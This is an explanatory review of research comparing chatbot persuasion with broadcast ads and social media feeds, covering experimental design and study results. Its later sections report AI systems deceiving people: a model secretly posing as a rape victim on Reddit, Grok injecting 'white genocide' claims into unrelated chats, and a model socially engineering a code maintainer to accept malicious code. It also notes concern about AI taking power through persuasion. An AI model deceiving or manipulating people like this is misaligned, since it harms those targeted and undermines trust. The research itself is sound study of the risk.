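# How persuasive conversational AI is compared with broadcasts and social media feeds

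## How a conversation differs from a feed or a broadcast, and how persuasion is measured

Conversational persuasion is an attempt to change someone's attitude, belief or action through a back-and-forth exchange. Canvassers do it on doorsteps and salespeople by phone. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (AI systems that produce text in reply to text), can hold separate conversations with millions of people at once. Governments, researchers and the companies that build these systems therefore want to know whether chatbots could change public opinion more than older media do.

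A broadcast sends one message to a mass audience, as a television or online video advertisement does. A social media feed is the stream of posts that a platform selects and orders for each user. A single advertisement or post is a static message. Everyone who receives it gets the same words or pictures, and unlike a chatbot, it cannot answer an objection.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives prices and audience sizes for a campaign that wants to reach American voters. According to Google's figures, a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip costs $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings, and a month-long campaign reaches about 42 million viewers. Campaign professionals thought $50 per thousand was closer to what they had paid around the 2024 election. The researchers also bought advertisements on Meta that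 invited people to talk to a chatbot, and priced such conversations on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), political chats lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid.

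| | Broadcast advertisement | Social media feed | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topic | The advertiser | The platform's ranking software, guided by what the user follows and clicks | Usually the user |
| Length of attention | Often 30 to 60 seconds | Seconds per post, over many posts | Several minutes, if the person stays |
| Ability to reply | None | None from the post itself, though other users can comment | At every turn |
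| Repetition | The same advertisement many times | Similar posts from many accounts | Only when the subject comes up again |
| Visible social approval | Little or none | Likes, shares and comments | None |
| Reach | Tens of millions in a month | Very wide but uneven | Many users, few of them there to discuss a given political issue |
| Cost to an outside campaign | Up to about 5 cents a showing | Nothing for an ordinary post, more for a promoted one | Roughly $2.40 to $3.70 a conversation |

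At the professionals' price for advertising, a conversation costs some 50 to 75 times as much as one showing of an advertisement. Conversations are also hard to get in large numbers. Chen and colleagues showed 8,253 people an advertisement that offered a dollar for a chat, and got 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, but its users have mostly come to ask about something else. The company could have the chatbot change the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a conspicuous case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began putting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

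Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence aimed at changing a belief or an action. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, by deceit or by exploiting a bias, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh. The two are hard to separate in practice, as *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges, because many ordinary exchanges contain both. An experiment that measures only how much people's beliefs or actions changed cannot show which of the two caused the change.

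### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg and colleagues followed the usual design in their experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants first rated how far they agreed with statements about a political issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a treatment group, which talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, or a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the treatment group minus that in the control group.

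Suppose the treatment group goes from 50 to 62 and the control group from 50 to 52. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group moved 2 points without any persuader. People may have seen the news or reconsidered when asked the question again. Random assignment justifies subtracting those 2 points because it makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and traits nobody measured, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

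With random assignment, the first rating is not strictly necessary, but it makes the estimate more precise. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the variance of the change between a person's two answers as 2σ²(1 − r), where σ² is the variance of the ratings (a measure of how widely they spread) and r is the correlation between the first and second answers. At r = 0.7 this is 0.6σ², so an experiment that compares changes would need about 40% fewer people for the same precision than one that compares only final ratings.

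Asking people for their opinion both before and after a message can bias the second answer. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* warns that some people stick to their first answer to stay consistent, while others change it because they guess that the researchers want to see a change. A control group that also answers twice corrects for part of this bias, but probably not all of it, since someone who has just spent nine minutes with a chatbot arguing for higher taxes knows which change the researchers are looking for.

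The meaning of a result depends partly on what the control group does. Often it gets a placebo, an activity of the same kind without the persuasive content. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control participants chatted with an AI about a non-political topic; Velez and colleagues had theirs chat about impressions of autumn. Both groups then experience the novelty of talking to a machine, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Akbulut and colleagues set a harder test, in which the control participants read information cards that favoured one side. An effect measured against that baseline is what the conversation adds to a one-sided text, and it is likely to be smaller than an effect measured against a placebo, even for an equally persuasive chatbot.

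Nearly all of these studies use forced exposure, meaning that the researchers assign people to receive the message and usually pay them for it.

### Three units that do not convert

Researchers report persuasive effects in three units. Points on a 0 to 100 agreement scale measure how far the average answer moved. Percentage points measure the increase in the share of people who took one side or acted on the issue. For example, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a rise of over 10 percentage points in the share of people who signed a real petition. The third unit is the standard deviation (SD). Researchers divide the average shift by the typical spread of answers in the sample, which lets them compare a study that used a five-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale.

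A 10-point average shift on a 0–100 attitude scale is a different finding from a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people who support a policy. Someone who moves from 20 to 45 on the scale has shifted 25 points but still opposes the policy, while someone who moves from 49 to 51 has shifted only 2 points but counts as a new supporter. The number of new supporters therefore depends on how many people started near the midpoint. Effects reported in standard deviations are also hard to compare across samples, because the standard deviation depends on how much answers vary. A 5-point shift is 0.25 SD where the standard deviation is 20, but only 0.14 SD in a more divided sample where it is 35.

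The effect of one conversation can be expressed as three figures. In one arm of an experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot openly argued once against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The effect was 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on the five-point answer scale, which is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On a single question about a payment of $1,500 a month, with neutral answers counted as votes against, the shift was 21 percentage points, so a newspaper could accurately report either 12 or 21.

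Whether a difference appears sometimes depends on the unit of measurement. Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with real campaign advertisements on three issues. The two were practically level when measured by the share of supporters, but the advertisements had a small, statistically significant lead of 0.059 points on the five-point scale.

### Seeming persuasive and being persuasive

An easier method is to ask readers how persuasive a text seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such impressions when it rated its o1 model a "medium" persuasion risk in 2024.

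People's impressions of how persuasive a text is are a poor guide to how much it changes their opinions. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK discuss subjects such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with GPT-5, which was randomly assigned a side. People rated the model as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but changed their opinions more when it disagreed. This is unsurprising, since a person who hears their own view repeated may find the case excellent but have little room to move further toward it. The size of the difference in opinion change is less certain, because the experiment had no control group without a persuasive chat, and people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway.

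Professional judgement is not much help in predicting which messages will persuade. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which campaign professionals and members of the public predicted the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. The professionals were no more accurate than the public, and neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a public health project from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, readers rated several short messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages, and across three studies none consistently beat a standard public health message at raising people's intentions to follow the guidelines.

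There is some evidence that people's ratings of a message reflect its actual effect. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude. But this is a correlation across people. Those who find a message convincing also tend to hold the attitude it recommends, and they may have held it before reading the message. The correlation therefore doesn't tell an evaluator comparing two messages, or two AI models, whether the one with the higher ratings changes attitudes more.

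### Reception and acceptance

Experiments show people a message that they might never come across otherwise. The political scientist John Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, divides opinion change into two steps: reception, in which a person encounters a political message and takes it in, and acceptance, in which the person adopts or rejects it. In the full theory, set out in his 1992 book *The nature and origins of mass opinion*, people who follow politics closely receive more messages but accept fewer of them.

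In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, written twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012) still considered the core of his model sound but believed the book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explained. Party leaders can change what their supporters tell a pollster about an issue, but those supporters may give the issue little weight when they vote. The same caution applies to any experiment that measures persuasion by survey answers.

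Chen and colleagues brought the two steps to chatbots, objecting that research on AI persuasion had measured almost nothing but the second. Together the steps imply a simple product:

average effect on a population = share reached × effect on those reached

An invented example shows why reach matters. Suppose a chatbot conversation moves people by 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and 1% of the population has one. The average effect across the population is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points. Now suppose an advertisement moves people by half a point and reaches 60% of the population. Its average effect is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, which is three times as large even though the advertisement moves each person it reaches one-twentieth as much.

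Researchers also use the formula in reverse, dividing the average effect by the share of people reached to estimate the effect on those people. In another arm of their experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip arguments about basic income into everyday conversations for eight weeks. The average effect on everyone assigned to that chatbot was 0.034 SD. Assignment raised the share of people who encountered such an argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 SD. This calculation assumes that people who never encountered an argument did not change their views at all.

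That assumption is reasonable for separate private chats but weaker for a whole society. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* points out that many people pay little attention to political messages and probably encounter them second-hand, through conversations with friends or friends' posts. Counting only the people who saw the original message would miss them.

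The second factor is also hard to estimate, because an effect measured under forced exposure may not persist outside the study. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if the video ran as a YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

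## Four views of how much chatbot conversations matter

The experts Chen and colleagues consulted disagreed about how much of a laboratory effect persists outside the laboratory, and people who study persuasive chatbots disagree about this too. Some think conversation is a stronger channel than any one-way message. Others think people are persuaded by the arguments and the back-and-forth adds little. Several political scientists reply that few people will have such conversations. Some people who worry about more powerful AI think the experiments leave out the most dangerous methods.

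### Conversation is a stronger channel

A chatbot can answer a person's objections as they come up, while the writer of an advertisement has to guess them in advance. Each answer also gives the person a reason to stay a little longer. Hackenburg and colleagues connect this to long-standing theories of communication in which conversation is a uniquely persuasive format. Research on human persuaders also often finds long conversations especially effective. Canvassers are expensive, but the computing for one chatbot conversation cost Chen and colleagues about five cents.

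The main evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI models changed opinions 41% to 52% more in conversation than through a short written message. They suggest that people who want to persuade others may routinely use chatbots instead of one-way messages, and that as models grow, conversation could gain more persuasive power than static text.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little support for a popular version of this view, in which the chatbot is more persuasive because it reads people well. The model persuaded best when they told it to supply facts and evidence. When they told it to imitate deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens at length and trades personal experiences, it persuaded less than when they simply told it to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Hackenburg also led, gives a similar explanation for why models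 beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models wrote much more and much faster, and their lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human speed and length.

Hackenburg and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether people would sustain such demanding political discussions outside a survey, and they mention theories that put a hard limit on how far anyone will move. In the contest with human experts, the persuaders and listeners were always strangers. A friend or a family doctor might do better than the debaters, because people already trust them.

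### The arguments do the work

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested the elaboration likelihood model, one of the best-known theories of persuasion. In this theory, people who think hard about a message change their minds more, and for longer, than people who take it in passively. A conversation should make people think because they have to reply.

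Earlier researchers had trouble testing this because talking to a canvasser differs from reading a leaflet in many ways. The canvasser is a person at the door who may use different arguments and is harder to ignore without being rude. With an AI model, researchers can keep most of these factors the same. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 make much the same core arguments in either a single message or a short conversation. Opinions typically moved by the equivalent of 2.5 to 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale in both cases, and the conversation had no clear advantage. They concluded that the quality of the content matters more than interaction or tailoring, so persuaders have a much simpler option than drawing people into conversations.

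In one of the conversations, the model offered no new arguments and instead used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that asks questions to draw out a person's own reasons for change. This often worked worst, though it should have worked at least as well as the others if interaction were persuasive in itself.

Argyle and colleagues leave open the possibility that conversation sometimes helps. Their participants talked with the model once, for a few minutes at most. The researchers think that repeated contact, or a bond between persuader and listener, might produce effects that their design could not detect, and that such social pressures may partly explain the success of human canvassers.

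### Reach decides

The Yale political scientist Joshua Kalla worked on the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Velez and colleagues, which both rest on the objection that a chatbot can't make anyone discuss politics. It has to wait for the user to raise the topic, or change the subject and risk annoying a customer. The people who do raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions are the hardest to change.

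A company that wanted to influence its users would therefore face a trade-off. Occasional, subtle arguments have little effect. More frequent or forceful ones might have more, but users would notice them, and so would outside auditors who asked the chatbot the same questions over time. Even the restrained chatbot that Velez and colleagues built made users somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. They did not use it measurably less during the experiment, but they were paid to keep talking to it, so it remains uncertain how much business a company would lose.

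Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), likewise expect most people to keep following little political news however widely AI spreads. They expect AI to matter more in other ways, such as by helping groups with few resources produce material or letting governments build their preferred accounts of events into the models.

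Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's influence should be visible by now but isn't, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use models that beat expert persuaders in experiments. When one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, only 1.7% of the voters responded. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have volunteered their attention and may not hold their opinions very strongly.

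The rest of Tadepalli's evidence is weaker. Much of it concerns AI-generated advertisements, which are static messages and reveal little about conversation. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans bought most of those advertisements and then did worse than the polls had predicted. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an effect of a point or less would be undetectable within an error of that size.

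Supporters of this view think the risk could grow. Velez and colleagues point out that a small effect could matter in a close election and that opportunities to persuade may increase as people use chatbots in more of their lives. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust and grow attached to them.

### Experiments leave out the most dangerous methods

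In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion much more broadly than changing survey answers. The definition includes deceiving people, building relationships with them, changing what they want or pay attention to, and creating new ideologies. Most experiments test a single text conversation with a stranger, under ethical rules that a scammer or a hostile government would ignore.

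Linch's most vivid example is an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly let an AI model argue on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The model's accounts variously posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and they ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The same model had ranked lower in OpenAI's own test, which Linch takes as a sign that ordinary tests understate what models can do. The comparison is shaky because the tests differed in more than the lying. OpenAI paid contractors to rate written arguments, whereas the Reddit result depended on users changing their minds.

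Other experiments have found mixed results on how much lying helps. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) let models lie and found that they could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Telling the models to say only accurate things made them much worse at promoting the theories. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information on ordinary policy questions, it became no more persuasive. Perhaps lies help most when few facts support a position, such as the claim that the moon landing was staged, and less on questions like rail fares, where either side can cite real facts.

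Linch also thinks, with good reason, that models can be more persuasive than researchers have made them so far. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most promising of a dozen or more candidate replies, and they describe the resulting gain as probably a lower bound. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company or government could train a model on records of which conversations had changed people's minds. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind much of this research, withholds most of its transcripts partly for that reason.

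Linch still rates the persuasive ability of present-day AI in the real world between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional, which is lower than the laboratory results suggest. Linch sees few effects in the world at large, and adds in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office work, whereas software companies rushed to adopt it. Linch worries about later systems that could surpass the best human politicians and diplomats, and considers such an ability central to many of the earliest ways AI systems might take power from people.

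Persuasion of this kind may need only a few targets. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) on the maintainer of an open-source project to get them to accept malicious code. The importance of such a case doesn't depend on what share of the public talks politics with chatbots.

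### Where the views are compatible

Conversations can be very persuasive and still change few minds overall. Hackenburg and colleagues measure the effect of each conversation, while Kalla, Velez and Simon mostly consider the effect on a population. Some researchers hold both positions. Ben Tappin, a lead author of the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but that highly persuasive messages rarely outperform average ones by that much. Velez and colleagues found that an open conversation was very persuasive once it took place.

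Linch and Tadepalli both find the experiments on AI persuasion impressive, but see little sign so far that AI is as persuasive outside them. Tadepalli treats this gap as a warning that success in tests may not carry over to messier tasks, in persuasion or elsewhere. Linch expects the gap to close as models improve.

Hackenburg et al. and Argyle et al. disagree more directly, since both compared conversations with single messages and got different results. But both found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little, and both attribute much of the persuasive effect to what the model says.

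### Where they part

Much of the dispute is about how persuasive older media are. An advertisement that persuades nobody has no effect, even if 42 million people see it. If field experiments showed that advertisements and feeds have almost no effect, chatbot conversations could matter more, even if they were uncommon. Small but real effects would strengthen the case that reach matters more, because advertisements and feeds have such large audiences. The effect of feeds is harder to measure than that of advertisements, because a user may see hundreds of posts on one subject and an experiment with a single post would miss any gradual build-up.

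Researchers also need to find out whether interaction itself makes a chatbot more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the model had more time and space in a conversation than in a 200-word message, so some of the conversations' advantage may come from additional facts. Argyle and colleagues compared one-sentence summaries of each treatment's main argument, but treatments with the same main argument can differ greatly in how many facts they contain. They also found smaller effects across their treatments. If conversation had improved on their single message by the same proportion as in the other study, the difference would have been close to the smallest their experiment could reliably detect. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

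A better test would have a second participant read the transcript of someone else's conversation. Both people would see the same words from the chatbot, but only one would get answers to their own objections. If the person in the conversation changed their views more, interaction would account for some of the persuasion. If both changed their views equally, Argyle and colleagues would be right about the cause, although a chatbot might still be the best way to get someone to read that many arguments.

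Personalisation and memory matter most to Linch's case. Knowing a person's age, party and stated opinion has so far made chatbots little more persuasive, but a chatbot that remembered a year of conversations about their work, marriage and health would know far more. The decisive test would compare a familiar chatbot that has access to those conversations with the same chatbot without access, both arguing openly for the same position. A large difference would mean that experiments with unfamiliar chatbots understate the danger. If the difference were tiny, those experiments would be a better guide to familiar chatbots than Linch supposes, and it would be more plausible that persuasion comes mostly from the arguments themselves. Memory could also help a chatbot find moments to raise a subject without seeming to change the topic, which would weaken the case that reach is the main obstacle.

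How much these conversations matter also depends on how long their effects last, since a change of mind that reverses before election day doesn't affect the vote. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, most of the models' effect on attitudes had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again months later. If the effects of conversations fade as fast as those of advertisements, conversations keep any initial advantage, but a campaign must hold them near polling day or repeat them, which makes reach even more important. If the effects last longer than those of a static message, that would support the claim that conversation is a stronger channel, and would also fit the theory that Argyle and colleagues doubted. Linch's argument would gain most if repeated conversations built on one another.

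Finally, the views differ on how often such conversations occur. Records of ordinary chatbot use can show how many people discuss a disputed issue, how long they discuss it and who raised it. If few people do so, and only briefly, the view that emphasizes reach is well supported. If many undecided voters begin asking chatbots whom to support, the laboratory results will become much more relevant to elections. The effect also depends on who these people are. Velez and colleagues expect them to be mainly committed followers of politics, who are hard to persuade, but someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may not have decided yet.

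## How much advertising and social media feeds change opinions

### One more advertisement

A single political advertisement moves the average viewer's opinion of a candidate by about one point on a scale from 0 to 100. That estimate comes from *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020), which tested 49 advertisements in 59 similar experiments on 34,000 people during 29 weeks of the 2016 American presidential campaign. In each experiment, some people saw one or two current campaign advertisements and others saw an advertisement for car insurance, then everyone answered questions about the candidates.

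The advertisements shifted ratings of the candidate in the intended direction by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot that argued openly about basic income moved people ten times as far. Some of that gap probably comes from the subject, because by 2016 most Americans had thought far more about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton than most people ever think about basic income.

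Coppock and his co-authors found little sign that a few advertisements were much more persuasive than average or that a few groups of viewers were much more receptive. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree. The researchers estimate that the true effects vary from one experiment to the next with a standard deviation of 0.07 points on the five-point scale. An advertisement two standard deviations better than average would therefore move viewers by about 0.19 points, which is less than 5 points on a 100-point scale.

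Any one of these experiments could have misled a reader who saw it alone. One result in early May suggested that an advertisement had backfired by nearly half a point on the five-point scale, and one in October suggested that an advertisement had worked by more than half a point. Samples of about a thousand people can produce such results by chance. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, political scientists might now have theories to explain effects that were due to chance.

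The viewers were also in the middle of a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands of advertisements, so the experiments measured the effect of seeing one more. If each additional advertisement had the same effect as the last, the total could be large. Coppock and colleagues could not test this directly, but they found similar effects in battleground states, where people see far more political advertising, so viewers may not tire of it quickly. According to research cited by Hewitt (2024), television advertising's small effects on each person can add up to enough to matter in a close election. Hewitt also reports that testing advertisements first helps campaigns find the better ones. This is compatible with the 2016 results, in which the spread of 0.07 points was tiny in absolute terms but larger than the average effect. A campaign that picks its best advertisement could therefore have several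 times the usual effect.

All of these viewers watched because a survey required them to. Chen and colleagues consulted experts, whose median guess was that only 14% of the effect would remain on YouTube. If so, an advertisement there would move each viewer by about 0.17 points out of 100. Evidence from actual voting is consistent with an effect of about that size. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field experiment with digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote in the precincts studied.

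### Letters, phone calls and doorstep conversations

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments in which campaigns sent mail, phoned, knocked on doors or advertised, and added nine new studies of canvassing. In the existing experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election persuaded about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the data. Kalla and Broockman describe the effect as zero, though they had fewer studies of television and online advertising than of mail and personal contact.

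The nine canvassing studies are especially relevant to chatbots because canvassing is a conversation. The canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, then made a case on that issue. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, a visit raised support for the canvassers' candidate by about 11 percentage points. In autumn 2016, the same canvassing organisation ran randomised experiments on presidential, Senate and other races, and its visits had no average effect on support for its candidates.

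Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference between general elections and other contests to party labels. In a general election, most voters can choose by party label, and by October they have heard nearly all the arguments they are likely to remember. Primaries and ballot measures, in which voters decide directly on a proposed law, have no such labels. Campaign contact raised the intended side's share by about 3 percentage points on ballot measures. The average effect in primaries was 4.5 points, but the range of plausible values included zero.

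Contact many months before a general election also seemed to have an effect of roughly 2 points, but in the few cases where researchers checked again later, the effect had gone by election day. The 2016 canvassers may have got round this by running experiments early, identifying the groups that responded and concentrating on those people in the final weeks. Some later results suggest this worked, although Kalla and Broockman warn that those results could be flukes.

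In presidential races, canvassers changed no more votes on average than leaflets did, even though canvassers could respond to voters. The lack of two-way conversation is therefore not the only obstacle to persuasion. A chatbot arguing for a presidential candidate in late October would probably have the same difficulty changing votes.

### Six weeks without political advertisements

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced all political advertisements in some participants' feeds with non-political ones. People in the Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

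Removing political ads made no detectable difference to what people knew about politics, how they felt about the candidates or whether they voted. The researchers could rule out a change in opinions of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations. They also found no detectable effect among undecided voters or people who would otherwise have seen the most political ads.

Most of the advertisements were not meant to persuade. Of the presidential ones, 26% were, while 46% asked for donations. People mostly saw advertisements from the party they already supported, and undecided voters saw fewer than people who had made up their minds. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the 2020 campaigns' advertising on these platforms changed few opinions, but weaker evidence about what a campaign could achieve there if it tried to persuade.

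The advertising may still have been worth its price. The data are compatible with as many as 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, and Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about six for television. Presidential advertisements cost around $25 per thousand showings. At that price, the 132 political advertisements the average Facebook user saw over the six weeks cost about $3.30, roughly what Chen and colleagues paid for one chatbot conversation.

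### Changing the feed

The advertising study was one of a series that Meta and outside academics ran around the 2020 election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the usual ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reduced how often people saw posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) paid people $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with people paid to leave for one week.

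Researchers ran two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to X's ranked feed or to a newest-first feed of the accounts they followed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, then moved those posts up or down in people's feeds.

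| Study | Change | Participants | Duration | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | 23,377 | Three months | No measurable change on eight attitude measures; effects of 0.12 SD or more ruled out |
| Allcott and colleagues | Leaving Facebook or Instagram | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | Six weeks | No significant change in polarisation on issues; political participation down 0.17 SD (Facebook) and 0.09 SD (Instagram) |
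| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked or newest-first feed on X | 4,965 | Seven weeks | Views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative after a switch to the ranked feed; no change after a switch away from it |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile partisan posts moved up or down on X | 1,256 | Ten days | Feelings towards the other party about 2 points cooler or warmer out of 100 |

When Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed, the users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Removing reshared posts did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess.

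Part of the explanation may be that little of what Facebook users see is political. Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from 54% to 36%, but political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw. That is about 18 political posts a day for someone who views 267 posts, the average in their control group, and many of them come from people and groups whose views the user already knows. Participants also reacted more often to the like-minded posts that remained, which partly offset the change.

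Leaving Facebook altogether had clearer effects, but mostly on what people knew and did. Those who left scored 0.10 SD lower on a test of recent news, posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. They may also have become slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, though this result was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, also found that people knew less about the news without Facebook.

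In the 2020 study, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce support for Trump by as much as if 1.3% of his voters had switched to Joe Biden. This effect narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, and opinions of Trump did not clearly change. A smaller experiment before the 2018 midterm elections had found that leaving Facebook brought the two parties' supporters 0.10 standard deviations closer on issues. The 2020 study could rule out an effect even half that size. Allcott and colleagues suggest that in a presidential year people hear so much about politics elsewhere that losing one source matters less.

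### Why X produced a different result

When Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment in the summer of 2023, about a quarter of participants were using the newest-first feed. The researchers switched some of them to the ranked feed, and this group ended up more likely to name inflation, immigration and crime as priorities, and 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not change. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

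People who switched the other way, from the ranked feed to the newest-first one, did not become more liberal. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had changed which accounts people followed. It showed more posts from conservative activists and fewer from news organisations, and some users began to follow the activists. Users who later turn the ranking off still follow those accounts and see their posts. An experiment that only turns ranking off, as the one on Facebook and Instagram did, could therefore find no effect even if the ranking had changed opinions earlier.

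This is plausible, but participants had chosen their original feed themselves, which weakens the comparison. People who choose a newest-first feed may differ from others in ways that also affect how they respond to a ranked one, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured, such as age and education.

The amount of politics on each platform probably matters too. About half of the posts in the X feeds were political, compared with about 7% for the median Facebook user. The two research teams used different software to classify posts, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

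The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues supports the idea that a feed can change attitudes when researchers alter the right part of it. They changed how much hostile material people saw without removing any posts. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of it ended up about 2 points cooler towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw less ended up about 2 points warmer. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes this as a shift that would previously have taken at least three years. Both descriptions are accurate, because hostility between American parties has grown by only about 0.02 SD a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues quote. But the participants were X users in the middle of a presidential campaign, and a change measured after ten days may not last for three years.

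### Why the numbers are hard to set beside a chatbot's

The chatbot in an experiment usually argues for one side of a question, but most feed experiments don't favour either side. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts, liberals saw fewer posts from liberals and conservatives saw fewer from conservatives, so the researchers looked for people becoming less extreme. They could not have found the whole group moving left or right, because the change didn't push it in either direction. The ranked feed on X slightly favoured conservative posts, which made up 17.1% of it, compared with 14.6% of the newest-first feed. Someone who spends nine minutes with a chatbot that argues only for higher taxes gets a much more one-sided message.

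The comparison groups differ as well. Unlike in most chatbot experiments, the control group in an advertising experiment still hears plenty of persuasion from the rest of the campaign. Studies of people leaving Facebook measure its effect compared with whatever replaces it. Participants who left freed up about 43 minutes a day and spent roughly 11 of them on Instagram, other social media and news apps.

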